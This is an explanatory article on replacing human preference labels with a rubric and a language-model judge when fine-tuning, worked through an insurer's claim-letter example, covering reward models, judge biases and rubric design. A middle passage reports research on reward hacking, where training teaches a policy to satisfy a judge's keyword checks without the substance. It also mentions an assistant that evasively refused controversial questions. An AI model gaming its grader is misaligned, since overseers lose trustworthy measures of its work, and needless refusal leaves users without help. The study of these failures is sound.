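# Fine-tuning a model with a written rubric and a language-model judge instead of human labels

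## What preference labels do, and what can replace them

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned grammar, general knowledge and a wide range of styles by predicting what comes next in a very large body of text. It narrows the model's behaviour to what a particular user wants, such as answering medical questions or drafting one kind of document. This has usually depended on people, who either write example answers for the model to imitate or compare its answers with one another. A newer method suits teams that have neither examples nor comparisons. The team writes a rubric, a list of what a good answer must do. A second language model, the judge, grades answers against the rubric, and training pushes the first model towards answers that earn higher grades.

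Consider an insurer that wants a model to write the letters in which it explains claim decisions. Its archive holds thousands of past claims, each with the customer's account, the assessor's notes, the contract wording and the decision. Every one of them can serve as a prompt. What the archive lacks is a single letter that anyone has graded. The old letters are templates with a paragraph pasted in, and nobody recorded which of them a customer understood and which led to an angry phone call. (Researchers call the model under training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning that has nothing to do with insurance. The insurer's document is therefore "the contract" from here on.)

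### Learning from examples and from comparisons

The direct method is supervised fine-tuning. The insurer pays experienced claims handlers to write good letters for a sample of the archive, then trains the model to reproduce them. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The training loss is the sum of −log(probability) over the tokens the handler wrote, and training adjusts the model to reduce this sum. Developers usually leave the prompt out of the sum so that the model learns to write letters rather than claim files. Lambert says in *Lecture 2* of his post-training course that 1,000 to 10,000 good examples can be enough for one domain. That is still a lot of letters for busy claims handlers to write, and the examples contain no information about what makes a letter bad.

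In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert observes that people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, and he says the same of models. He also notes that developers use preferences when a task has no right answer. For example, two letters can both be accurate but differ in how well they explain a refusal.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations for a supervised dataset of roughly 13,000 prompts. For a second dataset of 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Each pair of responses in a ranking gives one preference label, which records which of the two is better, so a ranking of four gives six labels and a ranking of nine gives 36.

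A preference label is a fact about a pair, while training needs a number for a single response. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the chance that A beats B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, so that r can be any number at all, turns the fraction into

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

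Two letters with equal scores each win half the time. A letter that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself, and adding ten points to every letter's score doesn't change the probabilities.

The reward model supplies the scores. Developers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and fit it to the pairs by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is about 0.13 if the preferred letter scores two points higher than the other and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so the correction is larger in the second case. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of the labellers in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of held-out labellers 69.6% of the time.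 The training labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. The models therefore matched a new labeller's choices nearly as often as the training labellers matched each other's, which is a respectable result given how noisy the labels are.

The policy starts to learn from preferences only then. It writes responses to prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more likely. In InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Everything the policy learned about human preferences at this stage came through the reward model, and this is where a judge with a rubric can be used instead.

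A policy that chases a learned score without restraint will find responses the score overrates. The standard restraint is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π_ref the model from which training started. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the bracket is the divergence. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a certain letter, that letter costs it about 3β points of reward, since log 20 is about 3.

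Lambert's *Lecture 10* derives the best policy under this objective, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Choosing a small β means trusting the score almost completely. If two letters are equally likely under the starting model and their rewards differ by one point, the better one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1.

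The InstructGPT labels had a large effect. Contractors preferred responses from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data showed about the same preference.

### What a label carries that a rubric may not

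Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. The labellers were not the customers who had written the prompts, so they had to guess what those customers wanted. Contractors hired by the insurer to compare letters would likewise have to guess what a customer with a flooded kitchen wanted. The insurer would give up those guesses by skipping the labels.

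The labels are also expensive. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at around $500,000, and says much of the first batches is thrown out while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. Each label is a single bit, so it doesn't show whether tone, length, accuracy or the labeller's mood decided the choice. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, look for an alternative partly because reward models fitted to preferences tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting.

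Preference labelling already begins with a written document, which is a further argument for substitution. Buyer and vendor agree detailed instructions for every task, and Lambert describes OpenAI's pages of guidance for the InstructGPT labellers as the specification that actually shaped the labels. On this view, a rubric is a more orderly version of those instructions, and the change is that a language model applies it instead of a contractor.

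That view is about half right, because contractors also fill gaps in their instructions. They will rank a correct, complete but faintly insulting letter low even if the instructions never mention insults. A judge that checks twelve criteria, none of them about tone, has no basis for deducting points. Whether the insurer can do without preference labels depends largely on how much of what it wants is unwritten.

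### Answers a program can check

For some tasks, a program can do the grading instead of people or a judge. It can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests, and use the result as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to Lambert, such rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models are, and many recipes that use them have dropped the KL penalty. A team that trains on a rubric cannot assume it can do the same, because its rewards come from a judge's grades rather than a program's checks.

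The insurer can use a script to check that the letter contains the claim number and that the sum it mentions matches the one in the file. No script can decide whether the letter explains why the policy covers a burst pipe but not a slow leak. *RubricHub* (2026), which presents a large collection of automatically generated rubrics, describes the obstacle as the need for a clear ground truth, which open-ended tasks lack.

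Rubrics are meant to provide some of the discipline of program-checked answers when there is no known correct answer to check against. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), defines a rubric by four properties: it states its criteria explicitly in ordinary language, organises them, splits them into independent units, and words each one so that different graders could check it and reach the same answer. Gunjal and colleagues formally treat program-checked answers as a special case of rubrics. A maths problem with a known solution is a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1, "matches the correct answer", which a program can check.

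The formal version also shows that "verifiable" tasks can still depend on labels. Matching a response against a correct answer requires someone to supply that answer, which is a label. Only some checks avoid this, such as Lambert's example of an instruction to respond entirely in lower case, which code can verify without an answer key.

### Five questions about "no labelled data"

Training a model "without labels" means different things in different papers, and what a team has to pay for depends on which meaning applies. Five questions distinguish these meanings.

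1. Did people supply outputs for this task, for the policy to imitate?
2. Did people supply preferences between outputs for this task?
3. Do reference answers, written by experts or by a stronger model, stand behind the rubric?
4. Did somebody use labels from other tasks to train the judge?
5. Did somebody use labels to check the result?

Databricks announced *TAO* as a way to train models "without labeled data". The method takes example inputs for a task, generates many candidate responses, scores them and trains on the scores. It uses no target outputs or preferences for that task, so the claim is true in the sense most customers care about. But the scores come from DBRM, a reward model that Databricks trained separately for enterprise tasks. The company says it did not train DBRM on the benchmarks used to evaluate *TAO*, but does not say what data it did use. The evidence that *TAO* works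 is the company's evaluation of its own product on benchmarks such as FinanceBench and BIRD-SQL, for which people had already produced answers.

Gunjal and colleagues train a policy on medical and scientific questions using a rubric for each prompt, with no preference pairs or example answers to imitate. A strong language model writes the rubrics, and in the main method it is given a reference answer that the policy is never shown. In one comparison, writing the rubrics with reference answers raised the policy's score from 32.0% to 35.9% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

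| Human labels | Ouyang and colleagues | Gunjal and colleagues | Databricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs to imitate | Yes, about 13,000 prompts | No | No |
| Preferences for this task | Yes, 33,000 prompts | No | No |
| Reference answers behind the rubric | No rubric | Yes, in the main method | No rubric by default |
| Labels inside the judge, from other tasks | No, the reward model used this task's rankings | Very probably, inside GPT-4o-mini | Training data of the reward model not stated |
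| Labels for checking | Yes, labellers' ratings | Yes, physicians' rubrics and an answer key | Yes, benchmark answers |

The entry "very probably" is an inference from how models like GPT-4o-mini are trained. Gunjal and colleagues used this commercial model as the judge without further training. It can follow a grading instruction because its maker trained it to follow instructions, and the documented method, at least in the InstructGPT generation, used demonstrations and rankings by contractors. Anyone who uses the judge therefore very probably relies on such human work indirectly. The same holds for the policy if training starts from a model already tuned to follow instructions.

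Some systems use preference labels explicitly. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes rubrics, another judges by them, and both learn from a dataset of labelled preference pairs. Other systems use the labels less visibly, to create the rubric itself. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) starts from labelled pairs, generates five candidate rubrics for each by default, and checks that a rubric consistently supports the labelled choice. The finished rubric summarizes those preferences, although it looks as if an expert had written it from first principles.

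The insurer can ask the same questions about its own plan. It has no letters to imitate and no comparisons. If a senior claims handler drafts twenty example letters to support the rubric, it has reference answers. If it rents a judge, it uses other people's labels indirectly and pays only for the computation. Somebody in the complaints department ought to read a few hundred letters before the first one goes to a customer, and those judgments are labels too. So the answer is no to the first two questions and yes to the other three. The plan still needs only hundreds of labels, most of them at the end, compared with tens of thousands for InstructGPT.

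### The four premises behind the substitution

Training on a judge's grades improves the letters only if four things are true.

1. The criteria express what the insurer wants from a letter.
2. The judge applies them correctly to the letters that the starting model writes.
3. The judge still applies them correctly once training has changed the letters.
4. What the policy learns on past claims carries over to new ones.

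Fine-tuning with a rubric and a judge works only as well as its weakest part. Even a perfect judge will reward the wrong responses if the rubric is poor. Training on preference labels has similar problems, since a reward model can also score responses incorrectly and become less reliable when the policy changes. The main difference is that preference labels start from a labeller's overall impression instead of written criteria.

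Criteria can miss what matters because it is easier to list what a letter should contain than all the ways it can go wrong. Most people would think to require that the letter name the contract clause, but few would think to write that it must not bury the decision in its fifth paragraph. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted 12,956 rubric items by what the judge has to check. Items that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that require a claim to be true, or something to be absent, carried 8.6%.

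A judge can misapply the criteria from the start of training. Mahmoud and colleagues had several candidate judges grade an untrained starting model's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, and compared each verdict with the majority vote of three much stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, credited a criterion that the stronger models rejected in 10.3% of its medical verdicts and 19.8% of its science verdicts. For the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the shares were 4.8% and 5.5%. Another candidate, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly credited 37.1% of medical criteria and wrongly refused only 1.0%, so nearly all its medical errors favored the answer. Language-model judges vary widely in reliability, so the insurer has to measure the one it intends to use. Databricks lists "a sufficiently accurate scoring method" among the things a user of its method needs,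 and meeting that requirement is most of the difficulty.

A judge that is accurate at the start of training may not stay accurate, because training favors whatever scores well. Suppose the judge gives credit for "explains how to appeal" whenever the word "appeal" occurs. This may hardly matter at first, since most of the starting model's letters that contain the word also contain the explanation. But training reinforces letters with high grades, whether or not they deserve them, so letters with the word and without the explanation become more common. The error rate measured at the start then no longer applies to the letters the policy writes. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as judge, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the judge newly credited between one checkpoint and the next. Early in training, all three stronger models rejected 39% of these new credits, weighted by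 importance. By the end they rejected 65%. Of the four premises, this is the one a team is most likely to forget, since testing the judge before training cannot reveal the problem.

Finally, the letters may improve only on claims like those in the archive. Past claims reflect past contracts, and a new exclusion or an unusual flood season will produce files unlike any in the training set. The evidence on this problem is mildly encouraging. Lambert recounts a study by Chu and colleagues (2025) that trained models on a navigation task and then changed the rules from compass directions to left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rules from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. A program could check the answers in that task, so the result is better evidence about learning from one's own attempts than about learning from a judge. The insurer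 could settle the matter with the test that Ouyang and colleagues ran, in which people rated responses to prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. It would need fresh claims, preferably under this year's contract, and readers who know what a good letter looks like.

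## How a language model acts as a judge

Using a language model's verdicts as training labels goes back to Anthropic's work on harmless assistants. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a model to refuse dangerous requests without asking people which responses were harmful. Contractors labeling data for their earlier assistant had rewarded flat refusals, so it often refused controversial questions and sometimes stayed evasive for the rest of the conversation. A written principle can be corrected by rewriting a sentence, without the new round of data collection that correcting the human labels would have required.

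### Constitutional AI, step by step

The constitution is a list of 16 principles, which the researchers say they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. Training starts with a supervised stage. A model that is already helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticises and rewrites each answer four times, using a randomly drawn principle each time. A pretrained model then learns to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

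The judge comes in at the reinforcement-learning stage.

1. The model from the supervised stage writes two responses to a provoking prompt.
2. Another language model reads the conversation, a randomly drawn principle and both responses, marked (A) and (B). One principle asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. The text breaks off where the answer belongs. The researchers take the probabilities that the model gives to (A) and (B) and rescale them to add up to one.
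4. A preference model, which is a reward model under another name, learns to predict the rescaled probabilities.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the policy against the preference model, as in InstructGPT.

The rescaled probabilities are soft labels. Suppose the judge gives (A) a probability of 0.6 and (B) 0.2, so that the label is 0.75 for A. Writing d for the gap r(A) − r(B), the preference model minimises

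−0.75 · log sigmoid(d) − 0.25 · log sigmoid(−d)

which is lowest where sigmoid(d) = 0.75, at a gap of about 1.1 points. A hard label records only that A won. It has no such resting point, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels, and they suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated: when the judge was 75% sure, it was right about three times in four.

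Large models judged more accurately when they reasoned in writing first. But the reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, which pushed the probabilities to nearly 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore clamped them to between 40% and 60%, which limits the target gap to about 0.4 points. Without the clamp, the policy learned to write more extreme responses.

The procedure removed only the human labels for harmlessness. The preference model was trained on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons by the judge and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons by people. The helpful model used in the supervised stage had also been trained on human preferences, and people had written 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful responses. Crowdworkers who compared the finished models found the constitutional ones less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness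 and harmlessness.

That comparison is a little unfair to the human labels. The crowdworkers were told to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one. The contractors who produced the older labels were not, and the researchers think those labels rewarded evasiveness. Part of the gain may therefore come from a better specification rather than a better labeller. Too much training on the judge's labels also made the policy overly harsh or led it to add stock reassurances that the user was valued.

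A constitutional principle is one broad question about two responses and is not written for a particular prompt, so it is not yet a rubric. Chen and colleagues place it early in a shift from overall verdicts to explicit criteria, which later led to rubrics of yes-or-no questions.

### The forms a judge can take

Later systems differ in what the judge reads and what it returns. Every form of judge also depends on the labels used to train its underlying language model, but the last column below leaves those labels out.

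| Form | Input | Output | Further labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Prompt, one response, criteria | A number, or yes or no for each criterion | None |
| Choice between two | Prompt, two responses, criteria | A or B, sometimes with probabilities | None |
| Group ranking | Prompt, all sampled responses, criteria | A score for each response | None |
| Scalar reward model | Prompt, one response | A number | Preference pairs, often from other tasks |
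| Trained rubric judge | Prompt, one or two responses, a rubric from a second model | A score or a choice | Preference pairs |

Scoring one response at a time is the simplest arrangement, but it produces ties. Four equally weighted criteria allow only five possible scores, so two very different letters that each meet three criteria both get 0.75. In *RUBRIC-ARROW*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested prompted judges on benchmarks where one response is known to be better. One model wrote a rubric and another applied it. The judge's accuracy averaged 71.3% when it saw both responses together and 42.1% when it scored them separately. A judge without a rubric reached 64.9%. Random guessing would average 50%, so poor judgment alone can hardly explain the 42.1%. Ties probably explain much of it, because a tie can never agree with a preference label.

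*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) supports that reading. Comparisons did better than single scores against human ratings of papers, but the advantage disappeared once the analysis corrected for where the scores fell on the scale, so it didn't come from a better ordering. If the insurer's training method uses only the ranking of the letters, single scores may be good enough, provided the scale is fine enough to separate them.

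Comparisons also require more judge calls. Eight letters make 28 pairs, or 56 calls if the judge compares each pair in both orders. OpenPipe's *RULER*, a tool for training agents, replaces all of these with one call. The judge reads every response to the same prompt and gives each a score from 0 to 1 with a short explanation, and training uses the scores directly as rewards. If the responses share any opening text, the software includes it only once. A team can use the default rubric or supply its own. OpenPipe recommends groups of four to eight responses because a very large group can confuse the judge.

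The design is based on the assumption that ranking several responses is easier than scoring each in isolation. It also relies on a property of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that reinforces responses scoring above their group's mean and adjusts for the spread of the scores. In OpenPipe's example, three jokes score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 would have the same effect on training. The relative spacing of the scores still matters, although OpenPipe concludes that only the ranking does. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would keep the jokes in the same order but put the middle one above the mean, so training would reinforce it. Group scores are also a poor measure of absolute quality. The best of eight poor letters may still get 0.9, so the insurer couldn't use the average score to see whether its letters were improving.

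A scalar reward model, such as the one behind Databricks' *TAO*, is not, strictly speaking, a judge. It learns its standard from past comparisons, so changing what counts as a good letter generally means retraining it.

### Judges that learn from preference pairs

A team can also train its own judge together with a model that writes the rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* does this with two copies of Qwen3-8B, both first trained to imitate synthetic examples. The judge then receives a reward when its choice between two responses matches the preference label, and the rubric writer receives one when its rubric leads the judge to that choice.

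Training freezes the writer while the judge learns, then freezes the judge while the writer learns. If both learned at once, each would have to adapt to a model that kept changing. The judge goes first because the writer tries different rubrics early on, which makes the writer's learning signal much noisier.

Jiang and colleagues use the same alternation but want a judge that scores one response at a time. This is harder to learn from pairs, since a label says that A is better than B but never that A deserves 0.8. Their judge grades each response n times. A grading of the better response earns a reward if it exceeds the average score of the worse one, and a grading of the worse response earns a reward if it falls below the average of the better one. If the noise in the gradings follows a normal distribution, the chance that such a comparison comes out right is

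Φ(Δ / (σ · √(1 + 1/n)))

where Δ is the true gap between the responses, σ the noise in a single grading and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. For a gap as large as the noise, the chance is 76% with one grading per response and 81% with four. It never exceeds 84%, however many gradings there are.

To reduce ties, Jiang and colleagues replace each yes-or-no answer with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". A criterion counts for 0.9 if the judge gives "true" a probability of 95%, and for 0.2 if it gives "true" a probability of 60%.

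Their reinforcement-learning stage uses only preference pairs, but the warm-up before it also uses grades from GPT-5-mini, a commercial model. The insurer has no preference pairs, so it would have to use a judge trained on other people's. It should also look closely at the rubrics that come with such a judge, because the rubric writer is rewarded when a rubric reproduces the labels, whatever the reason for those labels. If the labellers preferred long answers, the writer would be rewarded for criteria that favour long answers.

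### When the policy grades itself

In some systems, the model being trained is also the judge. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B write four responses to each new prompt and grade each one three times on a five-point scale. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, and the updated model graded the next round.

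After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the model's responses to those of a supervised baseline in 62.5% of comparisons and the baseline's in 9.8%. The model also became a slightly better judge, with its agreement with human rankings rising from 78.7% to 81.7%, although it had seen no new examples of grading. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small. The average length of its responses more than doubled, from 1,092 to 2,552, which the researchers note may have contributed to the win rates. In a blind check on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models, which is some evidence of real improvement.

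The method still needed human labels. The researchers first trained the model on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 grading examples, which they kept only if the grades agreed with human rankings. Adding the grading examples raised the judge's accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%, a far larger gain than the two rounds of self-training produced. The wording of the grading prompt mattered even more. The baseline model reached 65.1% when prompted to add a point for each quality a response showed, but only 26.6% when prompted to pick a quality level from a list.

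More recent systems combine self-grading with rubrics. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the policy grades its own responses against a rubric during GRPO. Each training step takes up to 30% less time because there is no second model to run. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model trained only on grades from rubrics it had written itself improved steadily at reasoning. In a control run with random numbers in place of the grades, the model did not improve and its accuracy suddenly dropped after about 200 steps, which shows that the grades carried real information.

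A model can also grade itself without criteria. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which the reward is the log-probability the model assigns to its own response. This reward makes responses that were already likely even more likely. If the insurer's model tends to write fluent letters that cite the wrong clause, it would write more of them.

### When judging is easier than writing

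Self-grading relies on Lambert's point that models, like people, can recognise a better answer before they can write one. Judging is easier because a writer has to get the facts, order and tone right at once, while a judge with a rubric answers one narrow question about a finished text. *AutoRubric* (2025) simplifies the judge's task further when training models to answer questions about images. Its rubrics list the reasoning steps that a sound answer should contain, so the judge can check the written reasoning against that list without interpreting the image.

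Judging loses this advantage when checking an answer means doing the task again. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested twelve judges on yes-or-no criteria that a program could check, drawn from two benchmarks. On IFEval, which consists of simple instructions such as "no commas", the judges judged 81% to 91% of the criteria correctly. On LiveCodeBench, they had to decide whether a program would pass a given test, and accuracy ranged from 46%, worse than a coin toss, to 97%. Both sets of criteria are objective, but to answer the coding ones, a judge has to work out what the program does without running it.

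The insurer's rubric would contain both kinds of criteria. A judge can check that a letter names a contract clause by reading the letter, but to check that the clause supports the decision, it has to interpret the contract and apply it to the claim, which is most of a claims handler's job. Dividing the judging into smaller steps may help. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge a solution one step at a time.

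### Giving the judge documents the policy cannot see

A judge can also have an advantage because it has more information than the model being trained. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) started with about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. A large model, GPT-OSS-120B, turned them into questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sees only the question, while the judge, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, also sees the response, the rubric and the passage. The judge grades every response during training, which costs less than using the larger model, which is needed only once to prepare the data.

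Splitting the grade into criteria also reduces random error. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and the weights are equal, the variance of the total falls in proportion to the number of criteria. Bhattarai and colleagues point out that this doesn't reduce systematic errors. If the judge scores every criterion too high, the total is also too high.

On held-out questions, training raised the policy's score from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% for supervised fine-tuning on the same corpus. The judge used in training also graded this test, and the researchers had not yet compared its grades with those of people or other judges. The results on outside benchmarks are better evidence, though they come from a single training run. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, rose from about 25% to about 33%. The policy did no better than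 guessing before training, so this is a real but modest gain. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks rose by about one and three points.

The insurer would have to choose carefully which documents to show only to the judge. The model being trained needs both the claim file and the contract to write a letter. If only the judge could see the contract, training would reward lucky guesses about what it says. A senior handler's note on which clause decides the claim would be a better document to hide, because it makes checking easier and the model can work out its content from the file. But the note would be a reference answer, which the handler would have to spend time writing.

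### Order bias

A judge that compares two responses may favour one position in the prompt, regardless of which response is there. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave three small judges 1,120 pairs in both orders. Verdicts were inconsistent in 25.3% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. Written criteria do not remove the problem. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared responses on six rubric dimensions, and swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average and 24.4% for the best judge. The inconsistency can be even greater with long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset.

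Whether a judge favours the first or second option depends on the judge and the task. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), judges of edited videos leaned towards the first. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards the second of two text summaries. Among the pairs where order affected the verdict, they chose whichever summary came second in both orders in 83% and 87% of cases, respectively. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no overall leaning. A team therefore can't apply a standard correction and has to test its own judge.

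Suppose the insurer compares letters from its new policy with letters from the old templates on 100 claims, and the judge sees each pair in both orders.

| Judge's choices over the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| New letter both times | 35 |
| Old letter both times | 25 |
| Whichever letter came first | 35 |
| Whichever letter came second | 5 |

If the insurer had always put the new letter first, the new letter would have won 35 + 35 = 70 of the 100 comparisons. If the insurer had always put it second, it would have won only 35 + 5 = 40. The first test would have shown a clear improvement and the second a decline, even though the judge and letters were the same. Using both orders gives 35 wins, 25 losses and 40 pairs in which the verdict depended on position. Counting each of those 40 as half a win gives the new letters 55%.

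Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal position bias. In *MEDit-Bench*, repeated runs in the same order agreed with one another 83% to 87% of the time, yet swapping the order cut the win rate of human editors from 55.6% to 20.2%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures repeatability separately from position bias, using a flip rate defined as one minus the share of the most common verdict over repeated trials, so a judge that always picks the first response gets a flip rate of zero, the best possible score.

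There are two common ways to combine the verdicts from the two orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only if the same response wins in both orders, and a tie otherwise. The alternating method described above averages the two verdicts, so a response scores 1, ½ or 0. It also saves calls by comparing each sampled response with a single fixed one, which the policy writes by always choosing the most likely next token. Eight samples, each judged in both orders, then take 16 calls.

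*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) links a judge's inconsistency to how close two responses are in quality, and argues that the close pairs matter least for recovering an overall ranking. A judge with an inconsistency rate of 30% may therefore still be useful for comparing finished models. The finding is less reassuring for someone training a model, because responses that a single policy writes to the same prompt tend to be close in quality, so training relies heavily on the pairs on which judges are least consistent.

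The order of the responses can bias a judge that ranks a group, but not one that scores a single response at a time. This bias is harder to test for in larger groups, since four responses have 24 possible orders and eight have 40,320. A team can only shuffle the responses and check a sample of the orders.

### Length and self-preference

Swapping the order doesn't reveal a preference for length, because a judge that always chose the longer letter would give the same verdict in both orders. Yuan and colleagues note a known correlation between the length of a response and its estimated quality, but this doesn't show bias, because longer responses may also contain more of what the reader needs. The insurer could test for bias by padding some letters with sentences that add nothing and checking whether their grades rise.

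Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own responses. Pombal and colleagues measure how often a judge marks failed criteria as met, then divide the rate for its own responses by the rate for responses from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge there, so its ratio is probably high partly because it rarely passed other models' failing code. Its own mistakes may also be harder to spot, but the ratio was still between 7 and 15 within three of four difficulty bands. On IFEval, which uses simple instructions, most ratios were only slightly above 1.

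Self-preference is smaller when measured in points, but it can still change a ranking. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own responses nearly 5 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would explain, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored its own nearly 11 points higher. The two Llama judges showed no self-preference on that benchmark. The bias was strongest when judges chose between two responses. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced it but did not eliminate it.

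Better criteria or anonymous responses are unlikely to stop judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), all eight medical judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, and seven still did so without a rubric. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection. Style seems to matter more, since *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting responses in a uniform style reduced self-preference. It also found self-preference in judges trained to reason at length.

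For the insurer, self-preference matters most if the model being trained and the judge come from the same model family. GRPO would cancel a bonus that every letter in a group received equally, because it compares each letter only with the others in its group. The bonus would still inflate any score the insurer reported to its management. If some letters sounded more like the judge's own writing, they would receive a larger bonus, and training would favour them.

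## How a rubric is written and turned into a reward

Suppose the insurer's managers agree on one criterion for every claim letter: "The letter is accurate, clear and complete." A letter may be clear but incomplete, so neither yes nor no is the right verdict. The criterion also includes none of the facts that would make a letter to a particular customer accurate. The judge therefore has to supply its own standard, which may differ between two letters about the same claim.

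### What makes a usable criterion

A usable criterion covers one thing, is specific enough for different graders to reach the same verdict, and can be checked using only the response and the criterion's own text. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, give these rules to the model that writes their rubrics, along with examples of good and bad criteria. A criterion requiring a response to name George Washington as the first US president and mention his two terms should be split in two. "Mentions the capital city of Canada" is bad because the judge has to know the capital, so it should be changed to "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa".

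*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a criterion constitutive if it contains the knowledge needed for grading, as in the Ottawa example, and presupposing if it leaves that knowledge to the judge. "Names the correct contract clause" is presupposing, while "Names clause 4.2, which excludes gradual leaks" is much closer to constitutive. But the second criterion requires a person or model to decide before grading that clause 4.2 settles the claim, and if that decision is wrong, training will consistently teach the mistake.

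Zhang and colleagues also want criteria to target substance rather than format, and to avoid near-duplicates. Shen and colleagues add a rule of thumb that the model should fail about half the criteria. GRPO learns nothing from a criterion that every letter in a group meets.

### General and prompt-specific rubrics

A rubric can be general, applying to every prompt, or specific to one prompt. For example, the criterion "States the decision first" suits every claim letter, but the one about clause 4.2 suits only claims for slow leaks. Prompt-specific criteria are usually more informative, but they are expensive when people write them. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in HealthBench, nearly ten per conversation.

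A team can use both kinds. Zhang and colleagues calculate the share of the available weight that a response earns on each rubric, then combine the shares:

R = 0.3 · (general share) + 0.7 · (prompt-specific share)

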